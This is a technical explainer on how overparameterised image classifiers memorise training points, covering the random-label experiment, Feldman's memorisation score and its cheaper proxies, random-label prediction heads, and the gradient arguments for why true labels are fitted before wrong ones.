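# Memorisation in overparameterised classifiers: how to detect it from training dynamics and when to limit it

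## What it means for a classifier to memorise a training point

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on many examples that people have labelled, adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. The network can match them by learning patterns that many examples share and that also hold for new inputs. It can also fit a single example through details that no other example has, which researchers call memorisation. More exactly, a training point is memorised if the model gives its label only because that point was in the training set.

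The literature uses the term more loosely than that. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found many papers that use "memorisation" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting", and some definitions that contradict each other. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish memorisation from overfitting, in which accuracy on new data falls after first rising. A model can become more accurate on new data by memorising particular points.

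### From a photo to a loss

Suppose a developer wants to sort photos into three classes, cow, camel and horse, and has several thousand photos, each labelled by a person. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. For this task, it takes a photo's pixel values as input and outputs three numbers, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cow, camel and horse become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, here cow.

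Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the photo's label. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the label is cow and 1.41 if the label is camel. The loss approaches zero as the label's probability approaches 1. For example, when the label's logit is 7 higher than both of the others, the probability is 0.998 and the loss is 0.002. The loss depends on the label rather than on what the photo really shows, so if someone mislabels a photo of a cow as camel, the loss is low when the model gives camel a high probability.

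Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each small batch of photos, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the average loss would change as each parameter increases. The computer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next batch. One pass through all the training photos is an epoch.

The developer wants the classifier to work on photos that nobody has taken yet, and so divides the labelled photos into training, held-out and test sets. Gradient descent fits the parameters using only the training set. The developer checks the model on the held-out set during training, for instance to decide when to stop, and measures its final performance on the test set after making all such decisions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe the problem behind this division, which is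 that a developer can compute the error on the training sample but wants a low error on the whole population of inputs. They note that much of statistical learning theory concerns when the first error is a good guide to the second.

### The random-label experiment

An overparameterised classifier has enough parameters to fit every training label, even random ones. It interpolates when it does fit them all, so its training error is zero. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on random labels and showed that they are overparameterised in this sense.

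They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and replaced every training label with a class drawn at random. Each image kept the same random label from epoch to epoch. In the animal example, this would mean labelling each photo cow, camel or horse at random, so neither the animal nor the background would help predict the label. They did not change the networks or the settings of gradient descent. For the main comparison they also switched off the regularisers, which are additions to training, such as a penalty on large parameters, that developers use to reduce overfitting.

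When labels are drawn uniformly at random from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, about one image in ten gets its true label. Experiments of this kind allow this deliberately, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains. If the draw always excluded the true class, the label "cat" would prove that the image does not show a cat, and a network could use that information instead of memorising.

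| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

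Guessing gives 10% on the test set, so the networks in the last column learned nothing that carries over to new images, yet they fitted their training labels almost perfectly. Training took only a small constant factor longer than it did on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set. With two regularisers, it still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

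The result is less strange given the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on n points with d input values each. Their construction uses d weights to reduce each input to a single number, a different one for each point. It then orders the points by that number and sets n thresholds, one just below each point. Each of n hidden units outputs zero up to its threshold and rises in a straight line after it, so the lowest point activates one unit, the next point two, and so on. The last n weights, one per unit, can therefore be solved in order, because each new weight corrects the output for the next point without changing the outputs for the points below it. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiment, 2n + d is 102,352, about a sixteenth of the number of parameters in the small Inception network.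 The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that gradient descent finds weights that fit the labels comes from the experiment.

The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both the true labels and random ones, but its test accuracy was 85.75% in the first run and 9.78% in the second. Training accuracy did not distinguish the two runs, so a low training loss is no evidence of a learned rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment also rules out the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of what a network could express, because random labels would then have left a high training error. They add an argument that needs no experiment. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a population are wrong in a way that nobody can predict. Even the best possible classifier then disagrees with 10% of the labels. An interpolating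 classifier has no training error, so its error on new data exceeds its training error by at least ten points, however much data the developer collects.

These results don't imply that networks memorise everything when the labels are true. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the random share, towards the 90% expected from guessing. The networks therefore learned from the remaining signal and memorised the rest. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points. On real data, it classified many images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time; on random data, the images differed much less. This is what we would expect if some real images fit patterns that the network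 finds early, since storing images one by one should work equally well for all of them.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different random starting parameters. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident but disagreed more with each other as training continued, so the label an unseen image received depended on the starting parameters. If every network had labelled each unseen image by its nearest training image, using the same distance measure, they would have agreed on those images too. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either the training or the unseen images.

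The networks did not store each image in isolation either, since they needed fewer epochs when the training set was larger. Attri and Guth found that the number of epochs needed to fit 95% of the labels followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. For random labels, a was about 34.7 and b was between 72,000 and 78,000, which gives roughly 59 epochs for 3,125 images but only 36 for all 50,000. The epochs needed for random labels still fell when batch size and step size grew with the data to keep the number of updates per epoch about constant, so the extra updates per epoch from a larger set do not fully explain the difference. Why adding unrelated images reduces the epochs needed is an open question.

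### Three kinds of memorised point

When labels are random, every training point is a candidate for memorisation. In an ordinary dataset most points are not, so we need a way to identify the ones that are. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines a point's memorisation score as the probability that the model predicts the point's label when trained with the point, minus the probability when trained without it. The table applies this test to four invented photos and a model that has learned to rely on the background, because most cows in its training data stand on grass and most camels on sand.

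| Training photo | Label | Prediction with the photo in training | Prediction with the photo left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| Ordinary cow on grass, labelled by mistake | camel | camel | cow |
| The only long-haired Highland cow in the set | cow | cow | horse |
| Ordinary cow on sand | cow | cow | camel |

The ordinary cow with the right label is not memorised, since thousands of similar photos lead the model to the same answer. The other three cows are memorised. Label errors like the mislabelled cow's are common in real data as well as in experiments. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. The Highland cow is correctly labelled but rare. The model has no other example to infer its label from,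 so memorising it may be the only way to get the next Highland cow right. The cow on sand is an ordinary cow with a correct label, and it is an exception only because the model relies on a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general.

All three can end training with a loss close to zero. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports a digit-recognition experiment with deliberately wrong labels. After 200 epochs, the networks predicted the wrong label they had been given for 96–98% of the mislabelled images, although early in training they had predicted the true class for most of them. For rare points, Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training typically reaches 95–100% training accuracy and usually fits even obvious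 outliers. They estimated memorisation scores of at least 0.3 for about 32% of ImageNet training images. The high-scoring images they inspected were a mix of atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled images.

Evidence that classifiers can memorise exceptions to a spurious feature comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The largest models had zero training error even on waterbirds over land, the smallest group, yet that group had the highest test error. Sagawa and colleagues gave the small groups extra weight in the loss, so underweighting cannot explain the high test error.

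The final loss therefore cannot distinguish a labelling mistake from a useful rare example, or either of them from an exception to a shortcut. For rare examples, using a different signal would not remove the difficulty. Feldman argues that a single example does not show whether others of its kind will appear in the test data, so a learner has to memorise useless rare examples to capture the useful ones.

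### Why a spurious feature is not itself memorised

The model in the animal example has learned a bad general rule, that cows stand on grass. This is not memorisation by the definition used here, because many training photos share the grass. If the developer removes any one of them and trains again, the model still answers cow for that photo, so the photo's memorisation score is close to zero. The model memorises the exceptions to the rule through example-specific features, which are details of one input that allow its label to be fitted without any shared pattern, such as the exact arrangement of pebbles behind one particular cow.

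The distinction matters because a shortcut combined with memorisation does more damage than the shortcut alone. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), the source of the cows and camels example, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a simple model on artificial data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the inputs had no example-specific features, the model used the spurious feature at first, but the exceptions kept the loss high until it switched to the feature that really determines the class, and it then did well on new exceptions. When the inputs had example-specific features, the model fitted the exceptions one by one, and the loss reached zero while it still relied on the spurious feature. Training accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the model would classify even the training images of cows on sand correctly.

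### The order of work

The first step in finding and handling memorised points in a trained classifier is to choose a measure, because the exact memorisation score requires many rounds of retraining and the substitutes that need less compute do not all measure the same thing. The chosen measure can then be used to find the epoch at which memorisation sets in, and after that the individual points. The next step is to judge the harm, because a mislabelled photo of a cow needs a different response from a correctly labelled photo of a Highland cow. Only then does it make sense to correct labels, stop training earlier or add a regulariser. The last step is to check the result on data that was not used in training, including photos without the usual backgrounds.

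## Choosing a measure of memorisation

Four kinds of measure need less computation than retraining without each point in turn. One requires known wrong labels, another many training runs, a third records from a single run, and the fourth an extra layer on the network.

### When the wrong labels are known

Memorisation is easiest to measure when the developer knows which training labels are wrong, usually because an experimenter changed them on purpose. Suppose an experimenter relabels some photos of cows as camels. The memorised fraction, M, is the share of these photos for which the model predicts camel. The retained fraction, R, is the share for which it still predicts cow. M and R need not add up to 1, because the model may predict a third class, such as horse. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* includes digit-recognition runs in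 which 80% of the labels were wrong. Around epoch 16, the networks predicted neither the true digit nor the digit on the label for 36% of the mislabelled images. By epoch 200, this fell to 3%.

M and R need only one trained model and one pass through the mislabelled points, but a model can predict a wrong label without having memorised it. Suppose 40 of 100 cow photos are labelled camel. After one epoch, the model is still poor and mistakes 20 of the 100 cows for camels, equally often among the rightly and wrongly labelled photos. It therefore predicts camel for 8 of the 40 mislabelled photos, which makes M 0.20. Yet the model would have made the same number of mistakes whichever 40 photos the experimenter had relabelled.

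To correct for this, the developer first calculates a chance level. For each mislabelled photo, this is the share of all training photos of the same true class for which the model predicts that wrong label, and the developer averages these shares. In the example the chance level is 20/100, or 0.20. The corrected measure is

κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance),

which is 0 here. Suppose that much later the model predicts camel for 38 of the 40 mislabelled cows and for 2 of the other 60. M is now 0.95, the chance level is 40/100, and κ is 0.55/0.60, or 0.92.

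The digit experiments show how much the correction can matter. In one condition, 40% of the images of each digit were labelled as the next digit, so all the errors for a class had the same wrong label. After one epoch M was 0.210, but the chance level was 0.194, so κ was only 0.02. M reached 10% after 1.8 epochs on average and κ after 6.9, so a developer who relied on M would have dated the start of memorisation about five epochs too early. When the experimenters spread the same share of errors over all nine wrong digits, M was 0.008 after one epoch, and both measures reached 10% at epoch 12. The correction therefore matters most when errors concentrate on a few classes, as human mistakes often do because people confuse similar things.

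Like M, κ counts only agreement with the wrong label. A model could predict horse for every cow labelled camel, and camel for every cow labelled horse, and M would be 0 even though the predictions depended entirely on the wrong labels. The same paper therefore includes a measure of how much information the predictions carry about the given labels once the true class is known. In the paper's runs this measure tracked M closely (median rank correlation 0.993), so M and κ should be enough for most purposes.

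The larger limitation is that all these measures require the true classes and cover only label errors. They therefore exclude the long-haired Highland cow and the cow on sand, which have correct labels.

### The memorisation score

Feldman's score applies to any training point, whether or not its label is right. For point i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ in a training set S, it is

mem(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without point i].

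Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the batches. If 98% of the models trained with the Highland cow classify it as a cow, and 5% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.93. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Later work often uses a lower one.

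The average score over all training points equals the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data, in expectation over the choice of training set. The left-hand probability averages to the training accuracy. The right-hand probability is for a model that has never seen the point, so it averages to the expected accuracy on new data, apart from the tiny effect of training on one point fewer. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a developer can estimate the total amount of memorisation from these two accuracies, but cannot tell from them which points account for it.

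Scoring individual points for memorisation takes many training runs. An estimate with a standard deviation of σ needs on the order of 1/σ² runs without the point, and every point needs its own runs. A standard deviation of 0.05 requires about 400 runs per point, or 20 million runs for 50,000 points. A standard deviation of 0.1 still requires about five million runs in total.

Feldman and Zhang reduced this to a few thousand by using every run for every point:

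1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the points.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each point, separate the models whose subset contained it from those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the share of the models trained without the point that predict its label from the share of the models trained with it that do.

They proved that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

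1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2,

where p is either the share of points in a subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. For 70% subsets p is 0.3. With 2,000 runs, about 600 models lack any given point and about 1,400 have it, so the bound is 1/600 + 1/1,400 plus a term too small to matter. This comes to 0.0024, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.05. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes.

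The bound applies to a slightly different quantity from the original score, because the models learn from 70% of the data. Larger subsets would reduce this difference but leave fewer models trained without each point. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% test accuracy, against 75.9% with all of it. By the argument about the generalisation gap, the estimates should then be a few hundredths too high on average. The ranking of points seems to change little. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports true leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images, and the subsampled estimates track them closely. Feldman and Zhang also found that networks with different architectures gave similar estimates when their accuracies were similar. They published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so developers who work with those datasets may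 not need to train any models to get them.

Leaving a point out to measure memorisation works only if no part of the network has trained on that point. To save more compute, Feldman and Zhang tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only the last layer on each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 CIFAR-100 images had a memorisation estimate above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. With the last layer retrained on 70% of the data, test accuracy was 75.8%, almost exactly what the original network achieved with all of it. The earlier layers had probably already learned from the images that the subsets left out, and had placed memorised images close to others of their class.

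### Cheaper proxies

Many researchers have looked for a substitute for the memorisation score that a developer can calculate from one ordinary training run. The consistency score needs more than one run, although it is usually listed among these proxies. It is the share of models that predict a point's label correctly when trained without that point, which is the quantity subtracted in step 4. When a network fits every training label, the memorisation score is one minus the consistency score, and both need the same runs.

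Records of the training run take much less computation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a running count of the epochs at which a model predicts a point's label. The count's ranking of points has a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the consistency score's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The count works because networks tend to fit points late when little else in the data supports their labels.

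Cumulative sample loss uses the same idea with more detail. It is the average, over all T epochs, of the cross-entropy loss on the point:

CSL(i) = (1/T) × (lossᵢ after epoch 1 + … + lossᵢ after epoch T).

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Towards Memorization Estimation* and linked it theoretically to both the memorisation score and the time a network takes to learn a point. They report that it is very similar to the full score and 10,000 times faster to obtain than measures that need retraining, since training computes the losses anyway. A newer variant, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

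Input-loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the pixels of a training image change slightly. If a model fits an image through details that no other image has, small changes to those details should raise the loss quickly. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports a cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, for networks trained with a penalty on large weights. These figures overstate the agreement because cosine similarity does not subtract the averages, so two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75. Curvature did pick out duplicate images with conflicting labels, which Feldman and Zhang's scores may have missed because their networks were not trained until they had memorised everything. Developers should compute the curvature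 with respect to the input. The formula in Li and colleagues' survey uses the weights instead, which gives a different quantity.

Curvature may also be more reliable for measuring memorisation in a whole model than for single training examples. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied image-generating networks in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Average curvature on training and held-out images indicated when a network began to copy its training data, but the curvature of one image did not predict how often the network copied it.

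Self-influence is an estimate of how much a training point affects the model's prediction on that same point, which is in principle what the memorisation score measures. Bayat and colleagues calculated it with TRAK, which uses checkpoints saved during training to estimate the influence of each training point on each target point. When the targets are the training points themselves, the self-influence values lie on the diagonal of the resulting table. The evidence that such estimates match measured memorisation is thin. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) compared TracIn, another gradient-based estimator, with a test of whether networks had memorised a feature that occurred in a single training image. The correlation was 0.43 across 30 handwritten digits. There was no strong correlation on clothing images or CIFAR-10, and networks memorised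 many unique features in images with low self-influence. Because the test concerns features rather than labels, it does not show how well TRAK's estimates would correlate with the memorisation score.

A measure can also correlate highly with memorisation scores over a whole dataset but fail on the points that matter most, those with the highest scores. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, trained one network on CIFAR-100 until it fitted every training label. They ranked the images by several measures taken from the final network and counted how many of the 500 images with the highest memorisation scores were in each measure's top 500. Choosing 500 images at random would find about five of them.

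| Measure from the final network | Spearman correlation with the memorisation score (size) | Found among the 500 most memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.507 | 19 |
| Highest predicted probability | 0.507 | 19 |
| Difference between top logits (margin) | 0.655 | 18 |
| Spread of the predicted probabilities (entropy) | 0.661 | 19 |
| Magnitude potential ratio, best setting | 0.763 | 88 |

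The paper's own measure, the magnitude potential ratio, uses distances between logits to compare how well an image is surrounded by other training images of its class with how well it is surrounded by the training set as a whole. It did clearly better, but still missed more than four fifths of the most memorised images. It also depends on a distance scale, and at the other scales tested it found between 50 and 88 of them. A developer without the full scores would not know which scale to choose. Single measures from the final network probably do badly because a network that fits all its training data has a loss near zero on almost every image, which removes most of the difference between images learned early and late. This is a reason to record losses throughout training, although the comparison did not include cumulative loss.

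Outsiders who supply training data can also manipulate the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers sellers in a data market that pays more for highly memorised points. The most effective attack in the paper treats an image as a matrix and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inverse. The seller does not need to know the other data or the scoring method. The altered images received high scores on several datasets, including from the proxies that need little compute. The paper also proves that if a training method is very accurate on the population, there are always new examples that would score highly. A developer should not treat a high score as a sign that a point is valuable when its supplier has something to gain from it.

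### Random-label prediction heads

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment showed what a network can memorise when its labels carry no information. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that runs while a network trains on its normal labels. Each training image gets a second label, drawn at random and then fixed. A second output layer, or head, receives the same representation of the image as the ordinary output layer and learns to predict the random label. Only this head learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network trains as usual. The measure is the share of training images whose random label the head predicts correctly.

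In one experiment, a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was trained on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels, so a guess would be right once in 100,000 times. By the end of training, a single-layer head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The network's representation therefore contained enough detail about individual images to tell most of them apart.

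Low accuracy early in training could mean only that the head has not had time to learn. Becker and colleagues checked this by saving the network after every epoch, freezing it, and training a new head from scratch on each saved copy, with the same random labels and the same amount of training. The new heads also did badly on the early copies, and failed on the untrained network. The rise in accuracy therefore comes from changes in the network. The check takes a lot of compute, but doing it once is enough to justify the method that takes less.

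They then attached a head after each of the transformer's 12 blocks. Accuracy was close to zero after the first block and high in the later ones. This is surprising, because the early blocks have barely processed the image and should still hold most of its details. A simple layer seems able to use those details only after more processing. The pattern did not hold in a language model trained to classify questions by topic, where accuracy peaked at the seventh of 12 layers and then fell.

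The 70% figure depends on the size of the head, so it does not measure the share of images that the network has memorised. A head with more possible random labels has more parameters and can predict more of the labels correctly. On CIFAR-100, a head with 1,024 possible labels succeeded only on small subsets of the data, while larger heads reached 100% on the full set. Accuracies are therefore comparable only when the head size and training set size are the same.

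Random-label accuracy also differs from the memorisation score in a more basic way. Becker and colleagues averaged each CIFAR-100 image's random-label accuracy over 50 networks and found a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. Noise does not explain this, since repeated estimates of random-label accuracy agreed with each other at about 0.9. Their explanation is that the memorisation score depends on whether other images help to predict a label. Two nearly identical photos of an unusual cow would both get low memorisation scores, because the network can classify either from the other, even if it stores the details of both. Neither counts as memorised under the definition used here. A random-label head is therefore a poor tool for finding memorised points, because it measures how much the network retains about individual images.

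Random-label accuracy works better for comparing whole networks. With 10% wrong labels added to ImageNet, three standard regularisers lowered both this accuracy and the network's accuracy on the wrong labels. The strongest settings of weight decay, which penalises large weights, brought both close to zero. The random-label head gave this information about memorisation without needing any wrong labels, and the same group turned it into a regulariser.

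### Which measure to use

If some labels are known to be wrong, M and R are the obvious choice, along with κ if the errors concentrate on a few classes or most labels are wrong. A developer who knows of no errors can create some by relabelling a small random share of the data in a separate run. That run shows how readily the training procedure fits wrong labels, but it reveals little about how the same network treats rare examples.

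The subsampled memorisation score is the best way to learn which points a network has memorised, if the compute is available. It is practical for small models: the digit-recognition runs described above took under two minutes each on one consumer graphics card, so 2,000 of them would take about two and a half days. A rough estimate needs fewer runs. With 500, Feldman and Zhang's bound gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a score of 0.9 from one of 0.2, but not 0.3 from 0.2.

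For a large model that a developer can train only a few times, cumulative sample loss is a sensible default because it adds almost no computation and reflects when the network learned each point. Its ranking is best used to shortlist points. The developer can then remove these points, retrain a handful of times and check whether the new models still predict their labels. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) similarly tests only the hardest 5% of training samples, on the assumption that the rest differ little in memorisation. However, the results of Torkamani and colleagues suggest that such a shortlist may miss many of the most memorised points. Removing similar points together can also raise their memorisation scores, since they no longer help to predict each other's labels.

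Random-label heads are most useful for comparing layers, training settings or regularisers when the dataset has no known wrong labels. The developer should keep the number of random labels, the head's design and the size of the training set the same across comparisons, and should not use the results to decide which images to remove.

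## Why true labels are usually fitted before false ones

Cumulative loss and other records from a single training run are informative because networks fit different points at different times. When some labels are wrong, a network usually predicts the true class at first, even for most of the mislabelled points, and fits the wrong labels later. The first phase is called early learning. Nothing in the training procedure marks which labels are wrong, so the order must have another cause, which is mostly how each point contributes to the gradient.

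### The gradient of a single example

Let z₁, …, z_C be the logits that a network outputs for a photo, one for each of C classes, and let p₁, …, p_C be the softmax probabilities. If the photo's label is class l, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_l. Writing out the softmax formula turns this into

loss = −z_l + ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_C).

If the logit of class k increases slightly, the logarithm grows at the rate e^z_k divided by the sum, which is p_k. The term −z_l falls at a rate of 1 if k is the label and does not change otherwise. The derivative is therefore p_k − y_k, where y is the one-hot label, a list with 1 in the label's place and 0 everywhere else. The list p − y is the gradient coefficient.

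Training adjusts the parameters θ rather than the logits, so the chain rule adds a factor:

gradient of the loss = J(x, θ)ᵀ (p − y).

J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes as each parameter increases. It depends on the photo x and the current parameters, but not on the label. A wrong label can therefore affect the gradient only through p − y, as Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, split the gradient in the same way to study sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that works well despite wrong labels.

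The classifier gives the photo probabilities of 0.67 for cow, 0.24 for camel and 0.09 for horse. With the label cow, the coefficient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the cow logit and lowers the other two. With the label camel, the coefficient is (0.67, −0.76, 0.09), and gradient descent raises the camel logit instead. Whatever the probabilities are, mislabelling the cow as a camel adds 1 to the cow entry, subtracts 1 from the camel entry and leaves the horse entry unchanged.

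The coefficient also determines how strongly a point affects the parameter update. Its entry for the given label is p_l − 1, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident in that label. A correctly labelled cow that the model already recognises therefore has almost no effect, while a cow labelled camel has a larger effect the more confidently the model recognises it as a cow.

### Eighty right labels against twenty wrong ones

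Suppose a training set has two classes, cow and camel, and includes 100 photos of cows, 80 labelled cow and 20 labelled camel. Early in training the model cannot tell these photos apart, so it gives each the same probability p of being a cow. Each correctly labelled photo then pulls the model towards cow with a strength of 1 − p, and each mislabelled one pulls it towards camel with a strength of p.

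| Probability of cow (p) | Pull of one correctly labelled photo | Pull of one mislabelled photo | Total pull towards cow | Total pull towards camel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4 | 19 |

At p = 0.5 all the photos affect the update equally strongly, and the net effect favours the correct labels because there are more of them. The model becomes more confident that every photo shows a cow, including the 20 with the wrong label. The loss on each of those 20 rises from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 1.61 at p = 0.8.

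At p = 0.8, the pulls from the correctly labelled and mislabelled photos cancel along the direction in parameter space that the photos share. If the model overshot to 0.95, the mislabelled photos would pull it back. The average loss cannot fall below about 0.50 while the model treats all 100 photos alike. Any further reduction requires treating them differently, which the model can do through example-specific features. No other photo opposes a pull along a detail that only one photo has. Each mislabelled photo now pulls along its own details with a strength of 0.8, four times the strength of a correctly labelled photo, so the model comes to memorise the wrong labels.

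Training fits each photo's unique details from the start, but at first the pattern shared by all the photos has a much stronger effect. Consider a linear model, whose score for a photo is a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose each input is the sum of a part common to all cows, with squared length a, and a part unique to that photo, with squared length b, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. At p = 0.5, a small step of gradient descent moves a photo's score towards cow by an amount proportional to 30a through the common part, because the 80 photos labelled cow contribute 40 and the 20 mislabelled ones subtract 10. The unique part moves the score towards the photo's own label by only 0.5b on the same scale. If a and b are equal, the common part has 60 times the effect. If b were more than 60 times a, the model would start to fit the wrong labels at once. Early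 learning therefore requires a pattern shared by enough points to outweigh the unique detail in each.

### A theorem for a linear model

Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that early learning and memorisation occur even in a linear classifier. Their data form two round clusters in d dimensions, one per class, with centres at v and −v, where v has length 1. Each coordinate of a point varies around the centre with standard deviation σ. A fair coin toss replaces each of the n labels with probability Δ, so about a fraction Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss from a random starting point.

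The theorem requires σ to be small enough for the given Δ, and d/n to lie between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. With 20% wrong labels, for instance, d must be between 0.8n and n. As n and d grow, the following hold with a probability that approaches 1:

- Up to some step T, the updates have a substantial component along v, the direction that truly separates the classes. The share of mislabelled points that the model puts in their true class rises from at most 0.5001 to more than 0.9999.
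- Over the same steps, the gradient coefficients of the correctly labelled points shrink on average, while those of the mislabelled points grow.
- As training continues indefinitely, the classifier comes to predict every label it was given, including all the wrong ones.

The proof of early learning generalises the 40-against-10 argument. In many dimensions a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to v, so at first the model barely separates the classes and all the coefficients are of similar size. The update then points towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label. Correct labels contribute v and wrong ones −v, which leaves (1 − Δ)v plus noise. T is the step at which the component of the weights along v reaches 0.1, and by then the correctly labelled points already contribute measurably less to the update than the mislabelled ones.

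The proof of memorisation uses Schläfli's formula for the number of ways a flat boundary through the origin can divide n points in d dimensions. When d is more than (1 − Δ/2)n, such boundaries can produce all but a few of the possible labellings, and random errors almost never produce one of those few. A boundary that fits all the given labels therefore almost always exists, and gradient descent on this loss is known to find one.

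The theorem establishes memorisation only in the limit of endless training, without showing when it happens or how much it lowers test accuracy. It assumes that errors are independent of the input, and the proof reaches 0.9999 only if σ is below about 0.005, which puts the centres some 400 standard deviations apart along v. The model is also not fully overparameterised, because with d below n there are always some labellings it cannot fit. For neural networks, the evidence comes from further theory and from experiments. In one experiment, Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, and later memorised the wrong labels.

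### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers had seen signs of this order before anyone had a theory of it. Arpit and colleagues found that some real images were consistently easy for networks to learn within one epoch. They also trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with 20% to 80% of the labels replaced at random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell. They also measured the share of held-out images whose predicted class could be flipped by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. This share rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting random labels. Fitting random labels on individual images requires a more complicated boundary between classes, so more images lie close to it.

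Later experiments tracked the mislabelled points. *Planning to Learn* (2026) includes an MNIST run with 30% of the labels flipped. The average probability the network gave to the wrong labels dipped early and then rose for the rest of training, as the example of the 100 cows predicts. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* found that networks at epoch 5 predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were.

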